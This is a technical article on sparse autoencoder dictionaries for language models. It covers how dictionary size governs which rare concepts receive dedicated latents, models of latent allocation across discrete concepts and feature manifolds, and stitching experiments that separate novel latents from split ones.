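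Explained variance cannot reveal this loss. If such a concept accounts for a tenth of the variance on the tokens where it occurs, it contributes about one billionth of the total variance. Five million concepts like it would have to be missing to lower explained variance by 0.005. The held-out set of a million tokens would also have only a 1% chance of containing any given one of them.

The percentages in the table are probably too optimistic, because neighbouring tokens are not independent. A passage about a rare disease mentions it repeatedly, and the next mention may be millions of tokens later. If a concept lasts for ten tokens each time it appears, a buffer of continuous passages contains only a tenth as many separate appearances as independently sampled tokens would. The chance of missing a concept with $p=10^{-8}$ in 160 million activations then rises from 20% to 85%.

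*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that the activations of the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance of the current token's activation. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) measured how many consecutive tokens a latent stays active on in five language models. The typical number increased with depth, except in about the last quarter of the layers, where it levelled off or fell slightly. Shuffling the tokens within each text removed most of this increase, so it was not simply due to deeper latents being active more often. A buffer of a given size may therefore contain fewer independent examples at a deep layer than at an early one.

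Keeping a few random tokens from each of many passages would reduce the problem without using more storage, but the subject model would have to process more text.

Training data that lacks the rarest concepts probably does little harm to a dictionary of 128,000 latents. With $k=32$, its average latent is active on about one token in 4,000, so the dictionary is unlikely to learn a latent for a concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens. Missing concepts matter more for dictionaries with many millions of latents, which researchers train partly to find rare concepts.

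## How large must a dictionary be to have a latent for a given concept?

A rare concept contributes so little to explained variance that researchers have to look for its latent directly to find out whether a dictionary has one. Templeton and colleagues did this for several hundred chemical elements, cities, animals and foods in their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. They found that whether a dictionary had a latent for a concept depended closely on the concept's frequency in text and the dictionary's number of alive latents.

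### The three dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues chose the model's middle layer because they expected to find abstract concepts there. In each dictionary, on average, fewer than 300 latents are active per token.

| Total latents | Dead | Alive | One over the number alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.03 million | once in 1.03 million tokens |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | once in 2.7 million tokens |
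| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million | once in 11.7 million tokens |

From the smallest dictionary to the largest, the total grows 32-fold but the number alive only about 11-fold.

### Looking for a dedicated latent

To test whether a dictionary had a latent for a concept, Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet a short prompt ending in the concept's name, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and noted the five most active latents on the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to. A human rater judged whether any explanation specifically named the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing the latent responds to. An explanation that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman would fail, but one that said "especially" Feynman would just pass.

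Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, or about 19 of the 32. Templeton and colleagues do not say how often the borough names occur in text, so we can learn little from this example about how a concept's frequency affects whether it has a latent.

The frequency test used four families of concepts: elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Each family had 100 to 200 members, ranging from common to very rare. The researchers preferred concepts with a one-word name that has few other meanings. To estimate a concept's frequency, they searched text similar to the dictionaries' training data for its name with a space on either side.

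### The frequency threshold

Elements that appear often in the text almost always had a latent, while those that appear rarely or not at all had none. For elements in between, the chance of having a latent rose with the logarithm of frequency along an S-shaped curve. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and the approximate frequency threshold was similar in all four families.

In each dictionary, the chance passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one over the number of alive latents. When Templeton and colleagues multiplied the frequencies by that number, the curves for the three dictionaries approximately coincided. The result can be written as

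$$P(\text{dedicated latent})\approx S\big(\ln(p\,n_{\text{alive}})\big),$$

where $p$ is the concept's frequency per token and $S$ is the common curve, which reaches one half when $p\,n_{\text{alive}}$ is slightly below 1.

A concept that occurs once in 3 million tokens probably has no latent in the smallest dictionary, where $p\,n_{\text{alive}}$ is 0.34. It has about an even chance of having one in the middle dictionary ($p\,n_{\text{alive}} = 0.91$) and is likely to have one in the largest ($p\,n_{\text{alive}} = 3.9$).

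The largest dictionary, with about 12 million alive latents, has a 50% chance of containing a latent for a concept that occurs about once in 12 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues infer that a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with on the order of a billion alive latents, roughly 85 times as many. If each latent needs a fixed number of training examples, the training data would also have to grow about 85-fold.

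### Dead latents and the billion

The estimate counts only alive latents, so the dictionary's total could be much larger. Across the three Sonnet dictionaries, each doubling of the total raised the number of alive latents by only about 63%. If that trend continued, a billion alive latents would require about 19 billion in total. But the trend depends on the training method. Gao and colleagues had only 7% dead latents in a dictionary of 16 million, and at that rate a billion alive latents would require only about 1.1 billion in total.

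Counting dead latents over a sample of only 10 million tokens can also misclassify working latents as dead. Suppose a latent responds only to a concept that occurs once in 11.7 million tokens. The sample contains 0.85 mentions of that concept on average, and if mentions are independent, it contains none with probability $e^{-0.85}$, or 43%. For a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, the probability is 99%.

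Real latents also activate weakly on related text, so this mistake is less common than the calculation suggests. Still, some of the 65% of latents counted as dead in the largest dictionary may be latents for very rare concepts. Testing the rule on a dictionary with a billion latents would require checking for dead ones over a sample of many billions of tokens.

### Why a threshold in frequency is plausible

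*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) gives a simple model of how such a threshold could arise. Suppose that concept $i$ is present on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens, always with strength 1. Each time it is present, it adds 1 to the loss if the dictionary has no latent for it, and only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ if the dictionary has one. Adding the latent therefore lowers the average loss by $(1-\lambda)p_i$, so a dictionary with $N$ latents minimizes its loss by giving one to each of the $N$ most frequent concepts.

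To reproduce the power laws seen in practice, the model assumes that frequency falls with rank as

$$p_i\propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}.$$

The rarest concept with a latent then has a frequency proportional to $N^{-(1+\alpha)}$. The concepts without latents together contribute a loss proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$, so $\alpha$ is also the width exponent.

Templeton and colleagues speculate that their result is connected to Zipf's law, under which the concept ranked $i$ is about $1/i$ times as frequent as the most common one. Zipf's law corresponds to $\alpha=0$, which makes the threshold fall exactly as $1/N$, but the error would then not follow a power law. The width exponents fitted on GPT-4 were 0.16 to 0.28. If $\alpha$ has those values, the threshold falls somewhat faster than $1/N$, and between the smallest and the largest Sonnet dictionary it would drop by a factor of 17 to 23 instead of 11.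 The rescaled curves would then differ by a factor of 1.5 to 2, which could easily look like approximate agreement on a logarithmic axis with a few hundred concepts.

Varying $\alpha$ between 0.16 and 0.28 changes the extrapolation for a once-in-a-billion concept only moderately. A dictionary would need about 380 to 540 million alive latents for an even chance of having one for that concept, which is still far more than the dictionaries in the experiment had.

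The model also predicts a sharp cutoff, but the measured curve rises gradually, probably in part because concepts differ in strength. If concept $i$ has strength $s_i$, a latent for it removes error in proportion to $p_i s_i^2$, so a rare concept that strongly affects the activation can gain a latent before a more common but weaker one. Errors in the estimated frequencies would blur the cutoff further.

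### Concepts with a continuous range

The one-latent-per-concept argument does not hold for a concept such as colour, which takes a continuous range of values. If the activations for these values lie on a curved surface (a manifold), adding latents can always make the approximation more accurate, because each latent can cover a smaller patch of the surface.

Suppose the loss on such a concept falls as $m^{-\beta}$ when $m$ latents cover it. The last of those latents reduces the loss in proportion to $m^{-(1+\beta)}$. A latent for the discrete concept ranked $D$ reduces it in proportion to $D^{-(1+\alpha)}$. At the best allocation the two gains are equal, which gives

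$$D\propto m^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}}.$$

If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of latents on the manifold grows faster than the number of discrete concepts with a latent, and eventually almost every new latent goes to the manifold. In one simulation in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, the most frequent concept was a manifold with $\beta$ far below $\alpha$, and a dictionary with 100 million latents had latents for only 3 million concepts.

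The Sonnet result is consistent with this scenario under the formula. When the manifold takes nearly all the latents, $m$ is close to $N$, and the frequency of the rarest discrete concept with a latent falls as $N^{-(1+\beta)}$. For a small $\beta$ this is nearly $1/N$, the same relation that Zipf's law produces with one latent per concept. A threshold near one over the number of alive latents therefore does not establish that 12 million alive latents represent 12 million different concepts. However, no one has shown that large language models contain manifolds that absorb latents on this scale.

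### Concepts without a latent of their own

If a concept lacks a dedicated latent, the reconstruction can still contain information about it. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could specify with one latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state. A thousand latents form almost 500,000 such pairs, so a dictionary may be able to describe far more concepts than it has latents.

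*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) describes a similar pattern for single tokens. The most common tokens each have their own latent, while less common ones share a latent with others. More frequent token sequences also activated fewer latents and had lower reconstruction error. This fits the idea that SAEs represent frequent patterns compactly and represent rare ones less accurately, using more latents.

A concept is easier to monitor when it has its own latent, because a few prompts can be enough to find that latent. When a concept is spread over several latents, monitoring it requires knowing which combination to look for, and each of those latents is also active for other reasons.

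Anthropic's researchers believe that most concepts in Sonnet still lack a latent. In a July 2024 note, they wrote that the largest dictionary has latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also knows about small coffee shops and street intersections in the city. Each neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks. The researchers concluded that there are probably at least 100 times as many concepts as the dictionary contains, and that the missing ones are correspondingly rarer. They compared these to dark matter, because their effects may be visible even if dictionaries cannot isolate them.

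A hundred times 12 million is 1.2 billion, which is close to the estimate from concept frequency, but the two estimates do not independently confirm each other. The coffee-shop argument generalises from one city and assumes that Claude has a separate direction for everything it knows about. If Claude represents a café through a combination such as "coffee", "small business" and "Mission District", the dictionary needs no additional latent for it. Similarly, the fact that the model knows a London borough's name does not show how it represents that borough.

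### Having a latent is weaker than detecting a concept

The completeness test checks whether a suitable latent is active on one prompt. It does not measure sensitivity, the probability that the latent is active when the concept is present in ordinary text.

Anthropic measured this for latents that Templeton and colleagues had presented as clear examples, including those for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the relevance of 160,000 passages of 128 tokens to each concept from 0 to 10. For each passage rated 9 or higher, the researchers checked whether the latent was active on any token. They excluded a fourth latent, for the Golden Gate Bridge, because too few passages mentioned the bridge.

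Most of the highly relevant passages did not activate the chosen latent. Claude rated a passage about proteins that stop severed nerve fibres from regrowing 10 for neuroscience, but the brain sciences latent was inactive throughout. Even so, the three latents ranked in the top 0.1 to 10% of the dictionary for how many of these passages they responded to. The most sensitive latents often had a less specific meaning. The latent most sensitive to the brain sciences passages seemed to respond to descriptions of experimental methods in studies of people. The best result came from a latent for the history of tourist attractions, which was active in every passage rated 9 or higher.

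Other latents related to the concept were often active in the passages that the chosen latent missed. One of these tended to activate very close to the word "brain". So several latents can share a concept even when one of them would pass the completeness test.

If a concept has a 50% chance of having a dedicated latent, the chance of reliable detection is therefore probably below 50%. But the completeness test can also miss latents. A latent that ranks sixth on the prompt is not examined, and one with a poorly written explanation fails even if it is perfectly specific.

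### How well word searches measure frequency

Searching for a name with a space on each side misses cases where a comma or full stop follows the name, as well as descriptions that don't use the name. It also counts unrelated uses of the same word. Templeton and colleagues mention the element lead, which is spelled like a common verb.

If the search finds the same fraction of mentions for every concept, the three curves still coincide after rescaling, but they are shifted. For example, if it finds half the mentions, a concept measured at once in 12 million tokens actually appears once in 6 million, and the true 50% point is about twice as high as measured. If the fraction varies by concept, the S-shaped curve also becomes flatter.

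*LMEnt* (2025), which presents tools for studying what language models learn about people, places and other entities, reports that some word searches for an entity's name found fewer than ten documents for very common entities and none for moderately common ones. Adding alternative names retrieved more text, but much of the increase was probably noise from ambiguous names. The Sonnet test avoided the worst of these problems by using one-word, mostly unambiguous names.

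The same choice limits the test to elements, cities, animals and foods, which are all concrete things with standard names. A word search cannot count how often deception, sarcasm or subtle bugs appear in text, so it is unknown whether such concepts follow the same curve. The dictionaries do contain latents for abstract concepts, including errors in code, but these examples do not show what fraction of abstract concepts have a latent.

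### Frequency in the dictionary's training data

Rarity could keep a concept out of a dictionary in two ways. The subject model may represent the concept weakly because it was rare in pretraining, or the dictionary's training text may contain too few examples for the dictionary to learn it. The Sonnet test cannot distinguish between these explanations because the dictionaries' training text closely resembled the model's pretraining text.

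Later work at Anthropic increased a concept's frequency in the training data while keeping the dictionary size fixed. The September 2024 report found that even the largest Sonnet dictionary had few latents specific to biological weapons. The most relevant ones responded to resources for making dangerous or illegal things in general, such as bombs and drugs. The researchers then added synthetic text about biological weapons to the dictionary's training data. After this change, the latent most important for predicting harmful biological prompts responded to text about modifying pathogens, and another important one responded to text about the spread of viral particles.

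The subject model was the same, so it must already have represented these distinctions. The original dictionary missed them because its training data lacked examples of them. The note doesn't report how many new latents there were, so it supports the role of training data but doesn't test the threshold.

According to the rule, a small amount of added text can have a large effect. If a fraction $m$ of the training data comes from a specialised collection where the concept has frequency $q$, its overall frequency becomes

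$$p'=(1-m)\,p+m\,q.$$

For a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens of general text and once in 100,000 tokens of the specialised collection, setting $m$ to 1% raises the frequency to about once in 10 million tokens. A dictionary with 12 million alive latents would then have a slightly better than even chance of having a latent for the concept, without becoming larger. This does not help find unexpected concepts, because someone has to know in advance which ones to look for.

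In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) developed this into a general method. They started with a public dictionary of 16,384 latents for Google's Gemma 2B and a sample of about 9,000 tokens of physics papers. They used a search system to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of text similar to the sample from a web collection, then fine-tuned the dictionary on that text. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the original dictionary on the whole collection.

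To measure coverage, they listed the ten output tokens that each latent promotes most strongly and counted how many tokens from physics papers appeared on at least one list. Both dictionaries had about 100 active latents per token, but the one fine-tuned on retrieved text covered a much larger share of the rare tokens, many of which were physics terms. This test doesn't show that the latents detect the concepts corresponding to the words they promote, but it confirms that coverage of rare material can improve at a fixed width.

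Muhamed and colleagues also changed the training loss. The usual loss is an average, which is why a concept's frequency matters so much. Their alternative is

$$\tilde L=\frac{1}{t}\ln\Big(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}e^{\,t L_j}\Big),$$

where $L_j$ is the loss on example $j$ of a batch of $B$ and $t$ is a positive constant. An example's influence on training is proportional to $e^{tL_j}$, so poorly reconstructed examples count for more. These are often the ones that contain rare concepts. The cost is precision: the resulting latents cover more concepts but give less exact control over each one.

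A concept's frequency in the training text can also differ from its frequency when people use the model. The Sonnet dictionaries were trained on ordinary text, with no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users. A concept that occurs mainly in such conversations could therefore be common in practice and still lack a latent.

### Evidence from other models

No published work seems to have repeated the Sonnet experiment on another language model, with several dictionary sizes and a count of concept frequencies. The closest tests use other kinds of data.

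For image models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared latents with human labels for features such as the markings of birds in photographs. Very few birds had purple underparts, and the dictionary did not learn a dedicated latent for them. This is consistent with the frequency rule, but one concept is not enough to determine a threshold.

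A larger dictionary has more chances to match a concept by accident, which can mislead comparisons of match counts across dictionary sizes. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on embeddings of satellite data, counting how many of 159 reference classes at least one latent could distinguish from the rest. For an untrained dictionary with random directions, the count rose from about 16 classes at 64 latents to 133 at 1,024. At one of the stricter cutoffs, a trained BatchTopK dictionary with 1,024 latents covered 116 classes and an untrained one covered 88, so training increased the count, but most of it would be there without training.

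The Sonnet test is less prone to this problem because it covered five latents per concept regardless of dictionary size, and an accidental match would have counted only if the latent's explanation also named the concept.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* found that more latents did not always improve the match with human labels, after the score of an untrained dictionary was subtracted. On one image model, the score for TopK dictionaries generally rose up to 2,048 latents, but the score for BatchTopK dictionaries peaked at 512 and then declined. This decline could happen if a larger dictionary splits a concept into several narrower latents, none of which matches the whole label.

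## Do added latents capture new concepts or subdivide old ones?

The extra latents in a larger dictionary can represent concepts that a smaller one missed, or they can divide a concept that the smaller one already covered, which is called feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) recounts an early example. A small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, while a larger one had three, which responded to letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. New concepts and feature splitting can both lower the training loss, so a falling loss is not enough to tell them apart.

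### Allocating latents between concepts

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) adapts a model that Ari Brill published in 2024 for neural networks in general. The simplest version, with one latent per concept, produces a frequency threshold. In the full version, a concept can be represented by any number of latents, and each one reduces the loss on that concept a little further.

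The model assumes that each latent serves only one concept and that different concepts occupy subspaces at right angles to each other. The loss on a token is then the sum of the losses on the concepts present, and the average loss is

$$L=\sum_i p_i\,\ell(m_i),\qquad \sum_i m_i=n.$$

Here $p_i$ is the fraction of tokens that contain concept $i$, $m_i$ is the number of latents that represent it, and $\ell(m_i)$ is its remaining loss. Training reduces to choosing the $m_i$. Real dictionaries violate both assumptions to some extent, since directions overlap and absorption makes some latents represent two concepts at once.

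Michaud and colleagues keep the simple version's power law for frequency and add one for the loss on each concept:

$$p_i\propto i^{-(1+\alpha)},\qquad \ell(m)=m^{-\beta}.$$

If $\beta$ is large, a few latents remove most of the loss on a concept, but if it is small, the loss falls slowly and added latents can keep going to the same concept.

At the best allocation, the last latent of every concept reduces the average loss by the same amount, because otherwise moving a latent from one concept to another would help. That amount is proportional to $p_i\,m_i^{-(1+\beta)}$, so

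$$m_i\propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}.$$

Frequency falls with rank as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, so the number of latents per concept falls as $i^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma=(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)$.

Let $D$ be the number of concepts that have at least one latent. The rarest of them has about one, which gives $m_i=(D/i)^{\gamma}$. Adding up the latents gives

$$n=D^{\gamma}\sum_{i=1}^{D}i^{-\gamma}.$$

Concepts with latents contribute a loss proportional to $D^{-\beta\gamma}\sum_{i\le D} i^{-\gamma}$, and those without contribute one proportional to $D^{-\alpha}$. How the total loss scales depends on whether the sum keeps growing with $D$.

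If $\alpha<\beta$, then $\gamma<1$ and the sum grows as $D^{1-\gamma}$. The number of latents $n$ is therefore proportional to $D$, so the number of concepts the dictionary captures grows in proportion to its size. Both parts of the loss fall as $n^{-\alpha}$.

If $\alpha>\beta$, then $\gamma>1$ and the sum approaches a constant. Now $n$ is proportional to $D^{\gamma}$, which gives

$$D\propto n^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}},\qquad L\propto n^{-\beta}.$$

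The loss from missing concepts falls faster than $n^{-\beta}$, so it soon becomes negligible. These exponents agree with those Michaud and colleagues derive.

For $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.2$, the number of concepts grows as $n^{0.8}$, so 16 times as many latents capture about 9 times as many concepts. The table compares this case with $\beta=1$, where the number of concepts grows almost in proportion to $n$. The values come from solving the sum above numerically.

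| | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts found with 1 million latents | 260,000 | 20,000 |
| Concepts found with 16 million latents | 4.1 million | 177,000 |
| Latents on the most common concept, out of 16 million | 91,000 | 3.6 million |
| Fall in loss from 1 million to 16 million latents | 74% | 41% |

With $\beta=0.2$, the ten most common concepts take more than half of all latents. The absolute numbers depend on the assumption that every concept has the same loss curve. But in the simulation of 100 million latents, a single common concept with a small $\beta$ was enough to cause crowding.

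Under this model, one also has to examine the latents, not just the scaling curve, to tell how fast the number of concepts grows with $n$. The measured width exponent is the smaller of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so an exponent of 0.16 is consistent with two very different cases. If $\alpha$ is 0.16 and $\beta$ is larger, the number of concepts grows in proportion to $n$. If $\beta$ is 0.16 and $\alpha$ is, for example, 0.5, the number grows only as $n^{0.77}$.

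### Concepts on curves and surfaces

A concept can have a small $\beta$ only if many latents can describe it better than a few can. The main candidate is a feature manifold, a concept such as colour whose values lie on a curve or surface instead of along one direction.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found a well-known example in GPT-2 small. They grouped latents whose decoder directions had high cosine similarity, then reconstructed activations using only one group at a time. One group produced a circle with the seven days of the week in calendar order, and others produced circles of months and of twentieth-century years. They call such a structure irreducible if no rotation separates it into either two independent parts or parts that never occur together.

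A circle lies in a plane, so four latents can reconstruct it exactly, with two for each axis because activations cannot be negative. Two of the four are active at most points, and on a circle of radius 1 their activations add up to 1.27 on average. With many latents spaced around the circle, a single latent with an activation of about 1 is enough at each point, so the L1 penalty falls by up to 21% even though the extra latents add no information. Michaud and colleagues found this arrangement when they trained ReLU dictionaries on an artificial circle, and the loss kept falling slightly until the circle had dozens of latents.

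However, the weekday circle may be a poor example of a continuous concept. In *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim moved activations around the circle in equal steps at an early layer of Llama-3.1 8B. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. They also looked for anything that might occupy the gaps. Adding a clock time to a sentence shifted the weekday activation by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as adding a phrase such as "very rainy". Neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing the activation towards the next day had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted.

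If the model has only seven weekday states, seven latents can cover them and there is little reason to add more. A character count is also a whole number, but it can take many more values, so more latents can usefully divide it. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters it has written on a line so that it can break lines at a fixed width. The model represents this count on low-dimensional curved manifolds, which families of latents divide into segments.

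### Which regime real dictionaries are in

Michaud and colleagues tried to estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ but did not settle the question. For $\alpha$, they ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope dictionaries by how often they activate. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, frequency fell with an exponent of 0.74 in the dictionary with 16,000 latents and 0.57 in the one with 32,000. They suggest this implies $\alpha$ is about 0.5 to 0.7 if latents correspond one-to-one to concepts.

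That step looks like a mistake. In the model, frequency falls with exponent $1+\alpha$, so the measured slopes would imply an $\alpha$ between −0.43 and −0.26. A negative $\alpha$ cannot describe the whole range of concepts, because the model's loss would then grow with $n$. The slopes cover only part of the range, and splitting and absorption also change how often latents activate, so the slopes are weak evidence about $\alpha$.

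A second estimate of $\alpha$ uses scaling laws for language models. If these models also learn concepts in order of frequency, published exponents of 0.07 and 0.34 would be values of $\alpha$. Michaud and colleagues call this approach highly speculative.

To estimate $\beta$, they trained dictionaries on artificial manifolds. On hollow spheres of 6 to 8 dimensions, where every point is the same distance from the origin, the loss fell with an exponent of only about 0.05 between 100 and 10,000 latents. This is below both language-model estimates of $\alpha$, so most latents in a large dictionary would go to representing such spheres.

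When the points instead varied in length between 0.5 and 2, the loss for both ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis.

A likely reason is that a latent with a fixed threshold can no longer pick out a small patch. Suppose a latent fires when a point's projection onto its direction is at least 0.9. A point of length 1 triggers it only within 26 degrees of that direction, a point of length 2 triggers it within 63 degrees, and a point of length 0.5 never triggers it. Concepts in real models usually vary in intensity, and Michaud and colleagues consider this result probably the strongest argument that manifolds do not absorb large numbers of latents.

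They also looked for crowding in real dictionaries. If many latents lie on a low-dimensional manifold, their decoder directions should be close together, but few latents in the Gemma Scope dictionaries they examined had an extremely close neighbour. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. They checked these neighbours in a dictionary of 262,000 latents and found that all of them were dead.

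This is good evidence against heavily tiled circles, since neighbours among just 26 latents evenly spaced on a circle have a similarity of 0.97. It is much weaker evidence against heavily tiled manifolds of higher dimension. In eight dimensions, 240 directions can all be at least 60 degrees apart, so no two have a similarity above 0.5.

Direct evidence from a language model shows some tiling. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained dictionaries of five architectures on layer 19 of Llama-3.1 8B, with 8 or 16 latents per activation dimension. For concepts such as colours, temperatures and years, they added latents to a set one at a time and measured how much of the manifold's variance the set explained. The explained variance levelled off only after the number of latents was well above the manifold's number of dimensions.

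The latents overlapped instead of dividing the manifold into separate segments. On the manifold of years, most dictionaries had latents for the final digit, each of which activated on every tenth year, and others that carried information about the decade. Bhalla and colleagues call this partly redundant arrangement "dilution".

Real dictionaries therefore do not use the minimal solution found on artificial manifolds of varying length. But this experiment does not measure $\beta$, which describes how the loss on a manifold falls as more latents cover it. Dictionaries could use a few dozen latents per manifold at every dictionary size without entering the crowded regime.

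### Stitching dictionaries together

Another way to find out what extra latents do is to move them into a smaller dictionary. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (Bussmann and Leask) did this with eight ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents each.

One study compared each latent in a larger dictionary with every latent in a smaller one, using the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. It classed a latent as novel if its highest similarity was at most 0.7. It classed the others as reconstruction latents, which mostly represent information the smaller dictionary already has. Overall, about 35% of latents were novel and the rest were reconstruction latents.

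To test these labels, they added the latents of the 1,536-latent dictionary one at a time to the 768-latent dictionary and measured the change in reconstruction error.

| | Novel | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the latent lowers the error | 628 | 281 |
| Adding the latent raises the error | 29 | 598 |
| Total | 657 | 879 |

Nearly all novel latents lowered the error. Most reconstruction latents raised it, because the combined dictionary then counted the same information twice. One novel latent responded to the phrase "make sure". The closest latent in the smaller dictionary, with a similarity of only 0.35, responded to words such as "suggest" and "note".

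The share of latents that count as new depends on the test. Judged by direction, 43% of the latents in this pair are novel, but 59% lower the error when added. Bussmann and Leask say they chose the threshold of 0.7 somewhat arbitrarily.

Suppose that a small dictionary has one latent for weekdays and a larger one has a latent for Monday. The Monday latent's direction is the sum of a part shared by all weekdays and a perpendicular part specific to Monday. Its similarity to the general weekday latent exceeds the 0.7 threshold only if the shared part is at least about as long as the specific part. The Monday latent can therefore count as either new or redundant, even though the larger dictionary has split an old concept in both cases. In a comment on their post, the researchers report that one weekday latent in the 768-latent dictionary split into latents for individual days in the 49,152-latent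 dictionary, which also had latents that responded to several days.

In the published version, Leask and colleagues added a control that compared dictionaries of the same size. They found a close match for 94% of latents, so only about 6% would count as novel without any increase in size. The difference between large and small dictionaries is therefore not mainly due to chance. However, other researchers have found much less agreement between repeated runs, and the control may not hold for much larger dictionaries.

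They also compared Gemma Scope dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The same two groups appeared, but adding a latent stopped helping at a similarity of about 0.4 instead of 0.7. A single threshold therefore can't be used to compare the share of new latents across models.

### What the redundant latents contribute

Reconstruction latents mainly shorten the description of each token. Replacing latents in a small dictionary with their counterparts from a larger one usually raised the error but almost always lowered L0, because one specific latent can replace several general ones.

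Bussmann and Leask also built a dictionary almost entirely from novel latents. They started with the 768-latent dictionary, went through the larger ones in order of size, and added only latents with a similarity below 0.7 to every latent already collected. After they retrained the decoder, a combined dictionary of 40,214 latents had a lower error than the original dictionary of 98,304. But the combined dictionaries used far more active latents. One with 10,485 latents had an L0 of 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary dictionary of 12,288.

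Splitting can help reduce error as the dictionary grows, even if it adds no information. If a specific latent replaces two general ones on a token, a novel latent can take the freed place without raising L0. In the GPT-2 series, error fell by about 40% from 3,072 to 98,304 latents, while L0 stayed between 42 and 44.

The sizes of the combined dictionaries also provide a rough test of crowding. The dictionary of 1,536 latents added 657 of its latents, or 43%. The next three sizes together added 42% of theirs, and the two after that added 40%. If $\alpha$ were 0.5 and $\beta$ 0.2, the share of latents for new concepts should have fallen by about half over this range.

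The nearly constant share is evidence against strong crowding in GPT-2 dictionaries of up to 49,152 latents. This evidence is not conclusive, because latents on a high-dimensional manifold can be far enough apart to count as novel. The procedure also compares each latent only with the latents it kept, which inflates the share in later rounds.

### Latents that combine concepts

Added latents can also combine old concepts. Leask and colleagues describe a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary needs six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can have a latent for each of the nine combinations, with only one active at a time.

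The L1 sparsity penalty favours a combined latent for colour and shape over separate ones, even if colour and shape are independent. If the two directions are at right angles and each has strength 1, separate latents have a total activation of 2. A combined latent has an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, which reduces the penalty by 29%.

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of the GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. The second autoencoder had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts that included science, famous people, astronomy and German. Given only the descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

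The second autoencoder explained 55% of the variance of the directions, so much of what a large dictionary's latents represent is a combination of more general pieces. These pieces resembled the latents of a dictionary of size 3,072. The remaining 45% of the variance could be information specific to each latent or error in the second autoencoder.

Combinations also complicate the stitching results. A latent that combines two equally strong, perpendicular concepts has a similarity of 0.71 to each, just above the threshold. One that combines three has a similarity of 0.58 to each and counts as novel, even though the smaller dictionary already contains all three concepts. Such latents must have been rare in the smallest pair, where almost all novel latents lowered the error, but they may be more common in larger dictionaries.

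### Counting concepts by counting latents

The number of alive latents can be higher or lower than the number of concepts a dictionary represents. Splitting, tiling and combinations raise the count, while describing a concept with several general latents can lower it. Narrow dictionaries also merge correlated concepts into one latent because this reduces reconstruction error, which Shi and colleagues call hedging. A wider dictionary that separates a merged latent corrects this mistake, although the change looks like ordinary splitting.

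Grouping related latents before counting them would help, but the groups depend on the similarity measure. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on latents for colours, days and temperatures. Decoder similarity failed to group latents for the same manifold, while measures based on which latents are active together did much better.

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two latents can have identical decoder directions and never be active together, or perpendicular directions and always be active together. But in the GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents, decoder similarity closely matched activation similarity for pairs with a decoder similarity above 0.5, so the stitching results for those dictionaries are probably not an artefact of using decoder similarity.

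Comparing activation patterns can also understate how well latents match when one splits. Suppose that one weekday latent splits into seven with the same direction, each accounting for a seventh of the original's squared activation. The formula that Suvorikova and colleagues derive gives each an activation similarity of only $\sqrt{1/7}$, or 0.38, to the original. They therefore propose a method that divides a latent's squared activation among several counterparts, so that one weekday latent can correspond to seven day latents.

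Even in a network with few concepts, the number of features counted depends on how the dictionary is trained. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports results for dictionaries with 0.5 to 16 latents per hidden neuron, applied to small networks that had learned three simple logical tasks. With an L1 coefficient of 0.01, the estimated number of features kept rising at every dictionary size tested. With a coefficient of 0.1 or more, it levelled off as the dictionary grew, though at 10 the dictionary suppressed the features entirely. Counts can still be useful for comparing two networks if the dictionaries have the same size and training settings.

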